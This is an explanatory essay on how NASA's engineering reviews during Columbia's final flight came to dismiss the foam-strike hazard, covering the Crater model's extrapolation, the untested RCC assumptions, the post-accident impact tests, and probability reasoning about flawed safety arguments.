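# How engineering reviews come to dismiss serious hazards when models are uncertain and data is missing

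## What does it mean to dismiss a hazard in an engineering review?

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 with seven people aboard. About 81 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers found the impact on film the next day. A review during the flight concluded that it raised no "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a problem that could cause the loss of the vehicle or its crew. On 1 February, Columbia broke up over Texas sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven. The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the loss to a hole that the foam had made in the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a heat-resistant material. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure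 behind it.

During those sixteen days, the managers treated the strike as harmless, although nobody had shown that it was. Investigators later went through more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, so we can follow that review almost hour by hour.

### What a review decides, and who takes part

An engineering review is a meeting, or series of meetings, in which the people responsible for a system decide whether to go ahead with, for example, opening a bridge, flying an airliner again after a hard landing, or launching a shuttle. They seldom do the analysis themselves. Specialists do it, and the reviewers decide from a summary. Safety staff usually attend too, to question what the others take for granted.

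NASA's last big review before a launch was the Flight Readiness Review, held about two weeks ahead. Senior managers heard the evidence that vehicle, crew and payload were ready, and the reasons for knowingly accepting any residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all measures have been taken. Columbia's review took place on 9 January. From two days before launch until landing, the Mission Management Team handled open problems. It included managers from engineering, systems integration, the contract office and the shuttle safety office, as well as the directors of flight crew operations, mission operations and life sciences at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Linda Ham chaired the team during Columbia's flight and reported to Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program.

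Engineering analysis made during a flight normally went first to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office, whose manager then presented it to the Mission Management Team. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance (the contractor that handled most shuttle operations), analysed the foam strike. They briefed the Mission Evaluation Room manager, Don McCormack, at seven in the morning on 24 January. An hour later he summarised their findings aloud for the managers, so the people with the power to act on the analysis heard it second-hand.

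NASA also had a rule for deciding which problems needed a team. Engineers called a problem "in-family" if the program had met it before, analysed it and understood it, and "out-of-family" if it fell outside that experience. United Space Alliance first classed the strike as out-of-family, which obliged NASA and its contractors to examine it jointly. Under standing procedures, the resulting group should have become a "Tiger Team", with written roles and a clear reporting line to the program's managers. It never got that status, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes it as working in "a kind of organizational limbo", with little guidance beyond a due date. The Mission Management Team also didn't follow program rules, which required it to meet every day of a mission. It met five times in sixteen days.

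### Hazards, models and proof

A hazard is a condition that could cause serious harm, whether or not it does. Foam coming off the tank was a hazard on the flights that landed safely as well, and the shuttle's designers had forbidden such debris in their original specification. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For the foam, the chance of losing the shuttle is a product of three chances:

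P(loss) = P(foam comes off) × P(it hits a vital spot, if it comes off) × P(the hit proves fatal, if it lands there)

The Board later put the first factor, the chance of losing foam, at roughly one flight in ten for the part of the tank that shed the foam on Columbia. The other two factors depend on where the foam goes and what it does when it hits, so we cannot estimate them by counting past foam losses.

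To estimate the last factor, engineers use a damage model, a formula or program that predicts how much harm a given event does to a system. Suppose an aircraft maker fires hailstones of up to 2 centimetres at a metal panel and fits a formula for the depth of the dent. The tests set the formula's validated range, the conditions in which engineers have checked its predictions against real results. If the real dents are always shallower than predicted, engineers call the model conservative, meaning that it predicts more damage than occurs. That is reassuring for stones of 2 centimetres or less. But an 8-centimetre stone has 64 times the volume of a 2-centimetre one and may crack the panel instead of denting it, so engineers cannot determine from the small-stone tests whether the formula is still conservative at that size.

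Now suppose an inspector knows only that the stone measured between 7 and 9 centimetres. He can manage this input uncertainty by running the formula for both sizes and reporting the spread. Model uncertainty is a separate doubt about whether the formula holds for stones of that size at all. More runs won't reduce it, because every run uses the same formula, and a formula for dents will return a dent however large the stone is. Better measurement can reduce the uncertainty about the inputs, but doubt about the model calls for a new test, a different model, or a direct look at the panel.

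Columbia's engineers were uncertain about both the speed of the foam that hit the shuttle and the model they used to assess the impact. Film analysis put the foam's speed relative to the shuttle at 625 to 840 feet per second. Because energy grows with the square of speed, a piece of a given mass would have about 1.8 times as much energy at the top of that range as at the bottom. The uncertainty about the model was much greater, because engineers had tested it only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than that.

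Ordinarily, whoever wants to fly has to show that flying is safe. NASA's "In-Flight Anomaly" category followed this rule. Once managers gave a problem that label, a named organisation had to resolve it, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. The Board found that during Columbia's flight, engineers instead had to prove the situation was unsafe before managers would seek pictures of the wing. When data is poor, neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden of proof tends to lose, and the choice of who bears it can decide the review before anyone presents a number.

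A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a footbridge, the claim might be that 200 people can stand on it at once. The argument would be that the steel can carry three times that load and the joints are sound, and the evidence would be a load test and an inspection of the welds. Because the steps are written down, a sceptic can challenge any one of them. The case covers only the stated use, so it gives no assurance that a lorry can cross safely. NASA's managers used something looser called a "flight rationale", which was a list of reasons for flying with a known problem.

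### Four ways a review can end

Reviewers can show that a condition is safe, knowingly accept the risk, leave the question undecided, or dismiss the hazard. Columbia's managers did all four between 14 and 24 January.

On 14 January a routine inspection turned up possible traces of strontium chromate, a toxic compound, on a spacesuit that belonged to another mission. A toxicology analysis found no risk to Columbia's crew. This hazard was "shown safe" because somebody asked a specific question and got relevant evidence.

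The accepted risk came up before dawn on launch day, when engineers reported that the material of a ring connecting the booster rockets to the external tank had tested below its minimum strength. The rules required the ring to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load expected in flight, and under worst-case assumptions it would not. The managers waived the requirement for this flight based on an analysis of the loads they expected. The waiver is debatable, but the managers knew which requirement the ring missed and on what grounds they were flying anyway.

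At the Flight Readiness Review, managers had not decided whether a cracked component called the Ball Strut Tie Rod Assembly was safe. They certified the shuttle with one exception, pending tests on this part, and on 14 January they kept the exception open for another day to wait for more data. They could wait because the shuttle was on its pad and the default was not to launch. There is no such default in orbit, because a shuttle has to come down before its supplies run out. If nobody actively keeps the question open, the flight proceeds just as it would if managers had decided the hazard was safe.

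A dismissal treats a hazard as needing no action or further inquiry when the evidence does not justify that. From outside it looks just like a hazard shown to be safe, since in both cases nobody does anything, and one has to look at what the decision rested on. For the foam strike, part of the answer is in the Mission Evaluation Room's log for 4:28 p.m. on 17 January, the day engineers discovered the impact. The manager on duty wrote that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend. The reasons he recorded for the low concern were the energy of the impact, the toughness of the RCC, and an analysis that supported one safe re-entry even after a penetration. So the managers had reasons. None came from a study of this particular strike, which, as the Board points out, had not yet begun. (Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend regardless.)

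NASA had official labels for two of these endings. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the threat was "known and understood" and did not endanger the crew or vehicle. "Accepted risk" meant that the threat was also known and understood, but NASA could not completely eliminate it and considered its circumstances unlikely to recur. In practice, NASA did not keep the two labels distinct. In 1992, foam from the same part of the tank caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the matter as an "accepted flight risk", while the office responsible for the tank closed it as "not considered a flight or safety issue". Managers argued over the wording again in October 2002, less than three months before Columbia's launch, and settled on "accepted risk".

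The foam seems not to have met NASA's own definition of either label, and calling such a risk "accepted" does not mean that anyone has weighed it. Foam loss was likely to recur, since cameras had recorded it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA also did not understand it well enough to explain why the tank's left ramp shed foam and the right one, as far as anyone could see, never did.

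### Why a safe landing proves little, and a crash less than it seems

A dismissal is a fault in reasoning, whether or not harm follows. In December 1988, debris struck the shuttle Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said that Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. According to Discover Magazine, retelling a SpaceFlightNow article, Mission Control studied the video and saw no cause for concern. Because the mission was secret, the crew had to send the pictures over a slow encrypted link, which probably spoiled them. AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018) reports that the flight controllers realized only after the mission how close the crew had come to death. Inspectors on the ground counted 707 dings and found one tile missing.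 The bare patch happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna, and Gibson told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

If that account is right, the controllers gave an all-clear that their pictures could not support, and the crew survived because of where an antenna was located. The Board considers the 1988 flight the better example because the crew inspected the damage at once, while nobody asked the 2003 crew to do so. The two views are compatible, since NASA sought data promptly in 1988 but then read too much into them.

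Outcomes are a weak guide to whether a review was sound. Suppose a review dismisses a hazard that kills the crew on one flight in ten. The probability that the next five flights all land safely is still 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Now suppose an organisation makes 200 decisions, each of which accepts, after careful review and on good evidence, a 1 in 200 risk of a fatal accident. The chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though every review was sound.

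The fair test of a review is whether what the reviewers knew at the time, or could have found out, supported their decision. Investigators find this test hard to apply because they know the outcome. The Board, for example, more than once calls an earlier incident a "strong signal" in retrospect. The strongest evidence about Columbia is therefore what people wrote before 1 February, such as the log entry of 17 January.

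Those records show three conditions in the same review. The damage model was doubtful because engineers applied it far outside its validated range. Pictures of the wing in orbit could have made up for the model's weakness, but engineers asked for them three times and never got them. And as the finding was passed up to managers, it came to sound more certain than the analysts had meant. The trouble with the model began first, on the weekend after launch, when a Boeing engineer entered the foam's estimated size, speed and angle and got an alarming result.

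## How did a prediction of severe damage to Columbia become a finding of no danger?

The Boeing engineer was running Crater, NASA's official program for predicting how deep a piece of debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. On Saturday 18 January, Boeing analysts had used film to estimate that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it hit the wing at about 750 feet per second and an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. The problem lay in the Debris Assessment Team's two models, one for the tiles under the wing and another for the RCC on its leading edge. Both gave alarming results, and the engineers discounted both, which turned out to be roughly right for the tiles but wrong for the RCC.

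### The Crater formula and its tests

Apollo engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids make. Shuttle engineers adapted it to tiles between 1979 and 1985, and afterwards used it mainly on launch days, to judge whether ice falling off the external tank was a threat. Nobody had used it during a flight before Columbia's. The Board prints it in this form:

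p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (Sₜ^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the foam piece, and ρₚ is its density. V is the component of the foam's velocity perpendicular to the tile's surface. If foam moving at 720 feet per second hits the tile at 13 degrees, V is 720 × sin 13°, or 162 feet per second. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is a constant taken from experiment.

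The exponents show how much each quantity matters. Doubling the foam's density deepens the hole by 21 per cent, doubling the tile's strength makes it 16 per cent shallower, and doubling the speed in excess of V* deepens it by 59 per cent. The formula is semi-empirical, meaning that its shape owes something to physics and its numbers to tests. The Board compared those tests with what the team assumed about Columbia's foam:

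| | Range covered by tests | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |
| Target | single tiles of one type | groups of tiles, of two types |

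The foam that hit Columbia was far larger than any piece used to test the formula, although its density, speed and proportions were within the tested range. An engineer who checked only those three would have thought the formula usable. The proportions are especially misleading because a small object and a huge one can have the same ratio of length to diameter. The larger block that Boeing's analysts considered measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board's best estimate of the real piece is 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the volume. Engineers had never fired anything larger than that test piece at a tile because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

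If the materials and the excess speed stay the same, the formula predicts that depth grows as L^0.45 × d^0.55, where L is the foam's length and d is its diameter. The foam cylinder used in the tests was 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch across. Enlarging it to 20 inches by 6 multiplies the depth by (20/3)^0.45, or 2.35, for the length and by 16^0.55, or 4.59, for the diameter, which is about 10.8 in total. A test hole a third of an inch deep therefore becomes a hole of 3.6 inches, deeper than any tile in the area where the team thought the foam had struck.

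That is only arithmetic. A cylinder with about 1,700 times the volume covers several tiles at once, catches on the edges between them and presses for longer. It might crush them all to a shallow depth, tear a few off whole, or bend the metal underneath. Crater calculates one depth for one tile, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The Board wrote that Crater's precision is unknown outside the tested limits.

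### From a hole through the tile to a safe return

*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) lists Crater's results for six places on the underside of the wing. The Boeing engineers dated these slides 23 January, the day before the briefing. Five of the six places had results for the ordinary, lightest type of tile, which was 1.7 to 2.8 inches thick there. Crater predicted holes 2.8 to 4.7 inches deep and roughly 26 to 33 inches long, and the hole was deeper than the tile at all five places. It predicted less damage to denser tiles, though at one place it predicted that the foam would go through those too.

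If Crater's prediction was right, bare aluminium would be exposed during re-entry and could burn through. According to the Board, the engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tile's denser, much stronger bottom layer.

The argument from the small tests assumes that a model that was conservative for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches is also conservative at 1,920 cubic inches. Nothing in the evidence justifies that extrapolation. The engineers knew about the gap between the tests and the flight, since Parker and colleagues noted that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database".

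The effect of that gap is clearest in V*, the speed needed to break the coating. In the tests, V* fell as the pieces got bigger, from 542 feet per second for a piece of 0.11 cubic inches to 208 for one of 3 cubic inches. For Columbia's foam, the engineers entered 33, in a row they labeled "flight" while the others were labeled "test". With that value, the formula predicts that a strike at 720 feet per second and 10 degrees would dig a hole 3.4 inches deep. With 208, the last measured value, it would have predicted no hole at all, because at 10 degrees the foam's speed into the tile is only 125 feet per second.

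The official Crater results seem to leave out the tile's coating. The printed equation, with the slide's speeds and angles and with V*, the coating term, set to zero, gives the listed depth to the nearest tenth of an inch at four of the five places with ordinary tile. It is a tenth of an inch off at the fifth. Leaving out the coating would explain why Parker and colleagues complained that Crater predicted damage under test conditions that had caused none. The equation could predict anything from an untouched tile to a hole through it, depending on the value of V*, which nobody had measured for debris of this size. The team had good reason to distrust the 4.7-inch result, but no better basis for accepting a smaller one.

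The engineers compared the formula with one real strike by a large piece of foam, which came from the same part of the tank in 1992 and left a dent half an inch deep in Columbia's tiles. With V* at 33 feet per second and an impact angle of 3.2 degrees, the formula gave a close match of 0.53 inches. But the angle was an estimate, and on the same slide another two degrees tripled the depth to 1.6 inches. One strike with an uncertain angle is not enough to determine V*. The engineers also expected that the 2003 foam had hit at a steeper angle than the 1992 piece, and they sensibly concluded that a small increase in energy could do much more damage.

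The argument from the dense bottom layer is better physics, because Crater leaves out that layer and including it would make any deep hole it predicts shallower. But to conclude that the layer would survive, engineers would need to know how it withstands a large block of foam that has already broken through the softer material above. Parker and colleagues cited no test of this, yet they stated that "even for worst case" the layer would remain, along with the pad that joins the tile to the wing.

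The engineers then based their heat analysis on this statement, assuming that 0.2 to 0.4 inches of dense tile remained wherever the foam had struck. On that assumption, losing one tile from the landing gear door would heat the structure to 540 °F, above its design limit of 350 °F, but the engineers entered "no issue". On 23 January, they still had no results for the two cases closest to Crater's prediction, a gouge 32 inches long and the loss of several tiles from the door.

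The standard of safety also changed. To decide how much heat the wing could take, the engineers borrowed criteria from a 1996 study of micrometeoroids and orbital debris, which are risks that nobody can control in orbit. Those criteria did not include the usual factor of safety, and they allowed temperatures well beyond the design limit and even small holes in the structure outside critical areas. This is defensible, because once a shuttle is in orbit with a damaged wing, getting the crew home matters more than the condition of the wing afterwards. But a wing that passes this test should be expected only to survive a single landing and then need repair. The slides concluded that a safe return was indicated, but this depended on the unfinished analysis of multiple lost tiles and did not rule out danger.

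*Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that NASA investigators later said the engineers may have "arbitrarily dismissed" Crater's results. That seems too strong, because the engineers gave reasons, and the one about the dense layer identified a real defect in the model. But they lacked evidence that the corrections were large enough.

### An ice formula for the leading edge

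The team had even less evidence for the RCC. In 1984 engineers had fired ice cylinders, 7/8 of an inch across and 3.75 inches long, at the material and used the results to check a formula similar to Crater. They wanted to help designers decide how thick the panels should be, and they considered ice the only realistic threat at the time. The formula was not intended for assessing damage during a flight or for foam strikes.

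Parker and colleagues applied the formula to a foam block measuring 20 by 10 by 6 inches, about 530 times the volume of the ice cylinders, traveling at 720 feet per second. The predicted penetration depth rose with the angle of impact, from 0.11 inches at 5 degrees to 0.23 at 15, 0.28 at 20 and 0.33 at 25. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the formula predicted that the foam would go through them at angles above about 15 degrees.

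The angle at which the foam hit the wing depended on where it struck. In *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface in STS-107*, Ortiz, Green and colleagues (2003) calculated possible paths from the tank to the wing. The angles were mostly low on the flat underside, below 10 degrees around the landing gear. They were as high as 22 degrees on the leading edge, which foam hits more squarely because it curves round to face the airflow. Ortiz and colleagues also warned that they could not predict the impact area well because of the "large uncertainty" in the trajectories.

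The Board reports that this work identified fifteen strike regions, with impacts on tile in twelve scenarios and on the RCC in only one, at 21 degrees. Interpolating between the formula's values for 20 and 25 degrees gives a depth of about 0.29 inches for that scenario, a quarter more than the panel's thickness. For the panel to hold, foam would have to do at least a fifth less damage than the formula predicted. The team judged that it would, because foam is lighter and softer than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the RCC further.

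It is plausible that foam would do less damage than ice, but the team had no measurement of how much less. Parker and colleagues recorded that no test data existed for this foam on RCC, and six slides later they wrote that 21 degrees was not a problem. They also listed the foam's density, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, with the results. If the formula used that figure, it had already allowed for the foam being lighter, and only the foam's softness remained as a reason to expect less damage than the formula predicted.

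The analysts had not drawn the fifteen scenarios at random, so one scenario out of fifteen cannot be read as a probability. Other evidence pointed towards the leading edge. In its log for the morning of 17 January, the Mission Evaluation Room recorded the debris hitting "the left wing leading edge near the fuselage". That afternoon a United Space Alliance manager wrote in an email that it had most likely struck the RCC, though he added that RCC was extremely resilient. The team still concentrated on the tiles. The Board suspects that the way the analysts presented the trajectories contributed to this, along with a long-standing belief that foam could not damage RCC.

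The source of that belief is hard to find. The news site Today reported that a Board member had looked for any record of NASA testing foam against RCC panels, or seeing a need to, and had found none. NASA had twice shot small pellets at the panels to imitate micrometeorites. As far as anyone could tell, people were confident because there had been no trouble.

### The analyst and the experts nobody asked

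Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater, and senior staff in Houston had provided formal training, but the engineer had used the program only twice before. The engineer had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of debris, but did not consult the staff at Boeing's plant in Huntington Beach, California, who had performed or overseen every Crater analysis until Columbia's flight. Boeing finished transferring their work to Houston in the month of the flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Brain Drain Linked to Shuttle Disaster*, about 80 per cent of the 500 engineers in California refused to move, so the company had to hire and train replacements in Texas.

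Consulting the California engineers about Crater might not have changed the finding, because they would have had the same tests, with the same limit of 3 cubic inches. Perhaps they would have known from experience where the formula stopped being reliable, or would have had the standing to say that it should not be used here. The Board does not claim that they would have reached a different answer. It does record that on 20 January staff at Huntington Beach gave the team heat data from two earlier flights with damaged tiles, so the team could easily have asked them about Crater too.

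### What the foam did in the tests of 2003

After the accident, investigators used a nitrogen gun at the Southwest Research Institute to fire foam at real shuttle parts, beginning with tiles mounted on a landing gear door. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) reports five shots at the tiles, at 717 to 827 feet per second and angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two left no mark, and the worst damage from the others was some small gouges that started at the edges of tiles.

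The institute also worked out why. Foam crushes a tile only if the pressure at the surface exceeds the tile's strength, and that pressure depends on the foam's speed perpendicular to the surface. The threshold was 224 feet per second for pieces of any size. Foam travelling at 720 feet per second reaches it only at an angle of about 18 degrees or more, but foam striking the flat part of the wing would have arrived at around five degrees.

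This threshold is close to the 208 feet per second that engineers had measured for their largest test pieces, and far above the 33 that Boeing used for the piece that struck Columbia. The institute thought that very thin test pieces had probably buckled before they could press on the tile with full force. If so, the threshold fell in the early tests because larger pieces were stout enough not to buckle, and it would stop falling beyond a certain size. Boeing had extended the downward trend past that size.

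So the team was right, or nearly right, that the tiles would suffer less damage than Crater predicted. But the foam was tumbling, and the end of a spinning block can strike faster than its middle. For a hit at 775 feet per second and 8 degrees, the institute calculated that 30 turns a second would add 150 feet per second at the end of the block, enough to dig a crater if the block was spinning in the right direction. Investigators later lowered the estimate to 18 turns a second, which would add about 90 feet per second and leave the total slightly below the speed needed for that.

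After five practice shots at fibreglass copies of leading-edge panels, investigators fired foam at a real RCC panel, number 6, which had flown 30 times on Discovery. The foam opened a crack 5.5 inches long. The Board thought this crack, if it grew no further, would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious harm. The investigators also learned that neighbouring panels share the force of a strike. In Spaceflight Now's report on the shot, Hubbard, who was in charge of the firings, described the force passing from panel 6 through the seal into panel 7 and on to panel 8.

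For the final test, investigators used a panel 8 from the shuttle Atlantis, because panel 8 was by then the most likely point of impact on Columbia. They fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at it at 777 feet per second. The foam hit at an angle of 25.1 degrees, which included three degrees to account for the effect of spin, and left a hole of about 16 by 17 inches.

The test was arguably a hard case, because the investigators aimed where calculation showed the highest loads and turned the block so that a full edge struck the panel. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that they believed the hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, though still within the range that would have let hot air in. The shot disproved the belief that foam was no threat to RCC, but its angle of 25 degrees was steeper than the 21 that the team had considered in January, so it doesn't strictly refute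 what the team said about 21. In the team's own table, the ice formula gives 0.33 inches at 25 degrees, well over the thickness of a panel, so the formula that the engineers had discounted was right for this shot, possibly by luck.

A much cheaper experiment also showed that foam could break RCC. In *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*, Melis, Pereira and colleagues describe firing foam cylinders, 1.25 inches across and 3 inches long, at four small strips of RCC. At 397 feet per second the strip was undamaged. At 555 and 600 the strips cracked, and at 695 the strip broke in two. These speeds don't apply to the shuttle, because a flat strip an inch and a half wide is much easier to break than a curved panel bolted to a wing. But NASA had been firing foam pieces almost as large at tiles since 1979, and testing four such strips at any time in those years would have been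 enough to cast doubt on the idea that foam was harmless to RCC.

During the investigation, NASA continued to rely heavily on Crater to assess the possible damage, and one of its working groups required that the new tests serve to validate it. Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the external tank, insisted that the foam could have been no larger than 855 cubic inches, despite what the Board called overwhelming evidence to the contrary. These disputes helped persuade the Board to take a more active part in the testing. The Board concluded that NASA's existing tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield.

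### What the team could have known in January

Engineers could not have done much of this during the flight. Melis and colleagues write that little was known before the accident about how the foam or RCC behaves on impact. There were better programs that calculate stresses from the properties of the materials and can handle large pieces, but neither Boeing nor NASA had approved them, because checking their results against tests takes a long time. The full-size rig took months to prepare and needed RCC panels that NASA could barely spare. Even with a perfect model, the engineers would have needed to know exactly where and how the foam had struck, since the same block could leave a crack that the crew might survive or a hole that would kill them.

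By 23 January the team's own slides included enough to show that its finding on the leading edge was unsupported. They noted the mismatch in size between the foam and the test pieces, the absence of any test of foam on RCC, the formula's 15-degree limit on impact angle, and possible impacts at 21 or 22 degrees. These facts did not prove that Columbia was in danger, but the engineers could have reported that the tiles would probably hold, by a standard meant for emergencies and subject to an analysis still under way. They could also have reported that they did not know where the foam had struck, and that if it had struck the RCC, the only available calculation predicted that it would go through.

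The engineers seem to have recognized this themselves. After an informal meeting on Monday 20 January, three days before they finished the slides, they wanted pictures of the wing.

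## How much do a doubtful model and a record of safe flights prove?

Pictures of the wing would have added little if NASA had already had good reason to believe that the wing was sound. NASA had two pieces of evidence for this. The Debris Assessment Team had done an analysis, although its engineers had overruled the alarming results of their own models, and foam had been coming off the tank for more than twenty years without ever bringing a shuttle down. Simple probability shows roughly how strong each piece of evidence was.

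### When the argument itself may be wrong

Imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The analysts may have made a mistake without knowing it, and their figure cannot allow for that, so the reader has to. If X stands for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, then:

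P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the report contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The possibility that the report is sound contributes 0.95 × 0.000001, or 0.00000095, to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If a more precise calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000, whereas reducing the chance of a serious flaw from 5 per cent to 1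 per cent would bring it down to about 1 in 10,000.

The correction matters most for very low figures. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same doubts would have changed it to 9.55 per cent, and nobody would decide differently. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper argues that the chance that such a number is wrong is much greater than the number itself.

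Nobody knows how often safety arguments contain serious flaws, but there are some rough guides. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also suggest splitting the question into three. The theory has to be adequate, the model has to apply the theory adequately to the case, and the calculations have to be correct:

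P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

A model can fail even when the theory is secure and the people involved are experts. In 1954 American designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Crater was in doubt for a similar reason. Its arithmetic seems to have been right, but the foam was far larger than the test pieces.

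A model may also be right about everything it covers but leave out the part that fails. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that failures of the heat-resistant tiles would destroy a shuttle on about one flight in 1,000, and that debris accounted for about 40 per cent of that risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA had made too little use of their work, which showed that 15 per cent of the tile area carried about 85 per cent of the risk. But their estimate covered only the tiles, and Columbia was destroyed by damage to its reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC).

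A flawed safety argument can still reach a true conclusion, so P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, can be far below 1. Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, put the yearly risk of one planet-destroying accident at less than 2 in a billion. According to Ord and colleagues, their analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

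### The objection that the number is a guess

The least certain figure in the worked example is the 1 per cent chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this quantity is the hardest to estimate, and a critic could reasonably say that multiplying one guess by another is no improvement on a careful calculation. The table shows what happens to the one-in-a-million risk when both guesses vary widely:

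| Chance that the argument is flawed | Disaster 0.1% likely if flawed | Disaster 1% likely if flawed | Disaster 10% likely if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

The critic is right that nobody should report 1 in 2,000 as a measurement, since the highest estimate is about 1,800 times the lowest. But even the lowest is eleven times the risk given in the report. Ignoring the doubt is also a guess, because it assumes the argument cannot be wrong.

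Reviewers can also start from the risk they would accept and calculate how small the unknown probability would have to be. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the chance that the safety argument is flawed is only 1 in 10,000. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. This method is useful because reviewers don't have to agree on an estimate and only have to say whether they are willing to defend the required one.

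*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the 1986 Challenger disaster, gives a more practical reply. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. NASA was in that position once Columbia was in orbit.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it, and the engineers relied on this when they discounted Crater's prediction. Doubt moves an extreme estimate back towards whatever one would believe without the argument. If the argument is that something is almost perfectly safe, the estimate of risk can hardly go any lower, so doubt raises it.

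Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flawed arguments does not rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so there is no reason to prefer either. But there is an obvious way for foam to break a wing when it hits at 500 miles an hour. Independent arguments can also reduce the doubt. If two unrelated arguments for safety each have a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 per cent. The reasons that the Mission Evaluation Room logged on 17 January, however, were hardly independent. The toughness of the RCC and the low energy of the impact both supported safety only if engineers already knew how much foam RCC could withstand, which nobody had tested.

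The team argued that foam hitting the leading edge at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate it. Suppose a reviewer in January thought this argument had a one in three chance of being wrong. Suppose he also thought that, if it was wrong, there was a one in ten chance that foam had hit the RCC and left a fatal hole. The risk to the crew would then be about 1 in 30. I invented these figures, and a reviewer might have chosen lower ones. But with the same doubt about the argument, he could get the risk down to 1 in 1,000 only by putting the chance of a fatal hole, if the argument was wrong, at 3 in 1,000. I know of nothing in the team's slides that would support such a figure.

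### How foam loss became acceptable

The belief that foam could not seriously damage a shuttle had developed gradually from the flight record. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of Columbia's tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Engineers said that if they had expected that much debris, they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle to fly.

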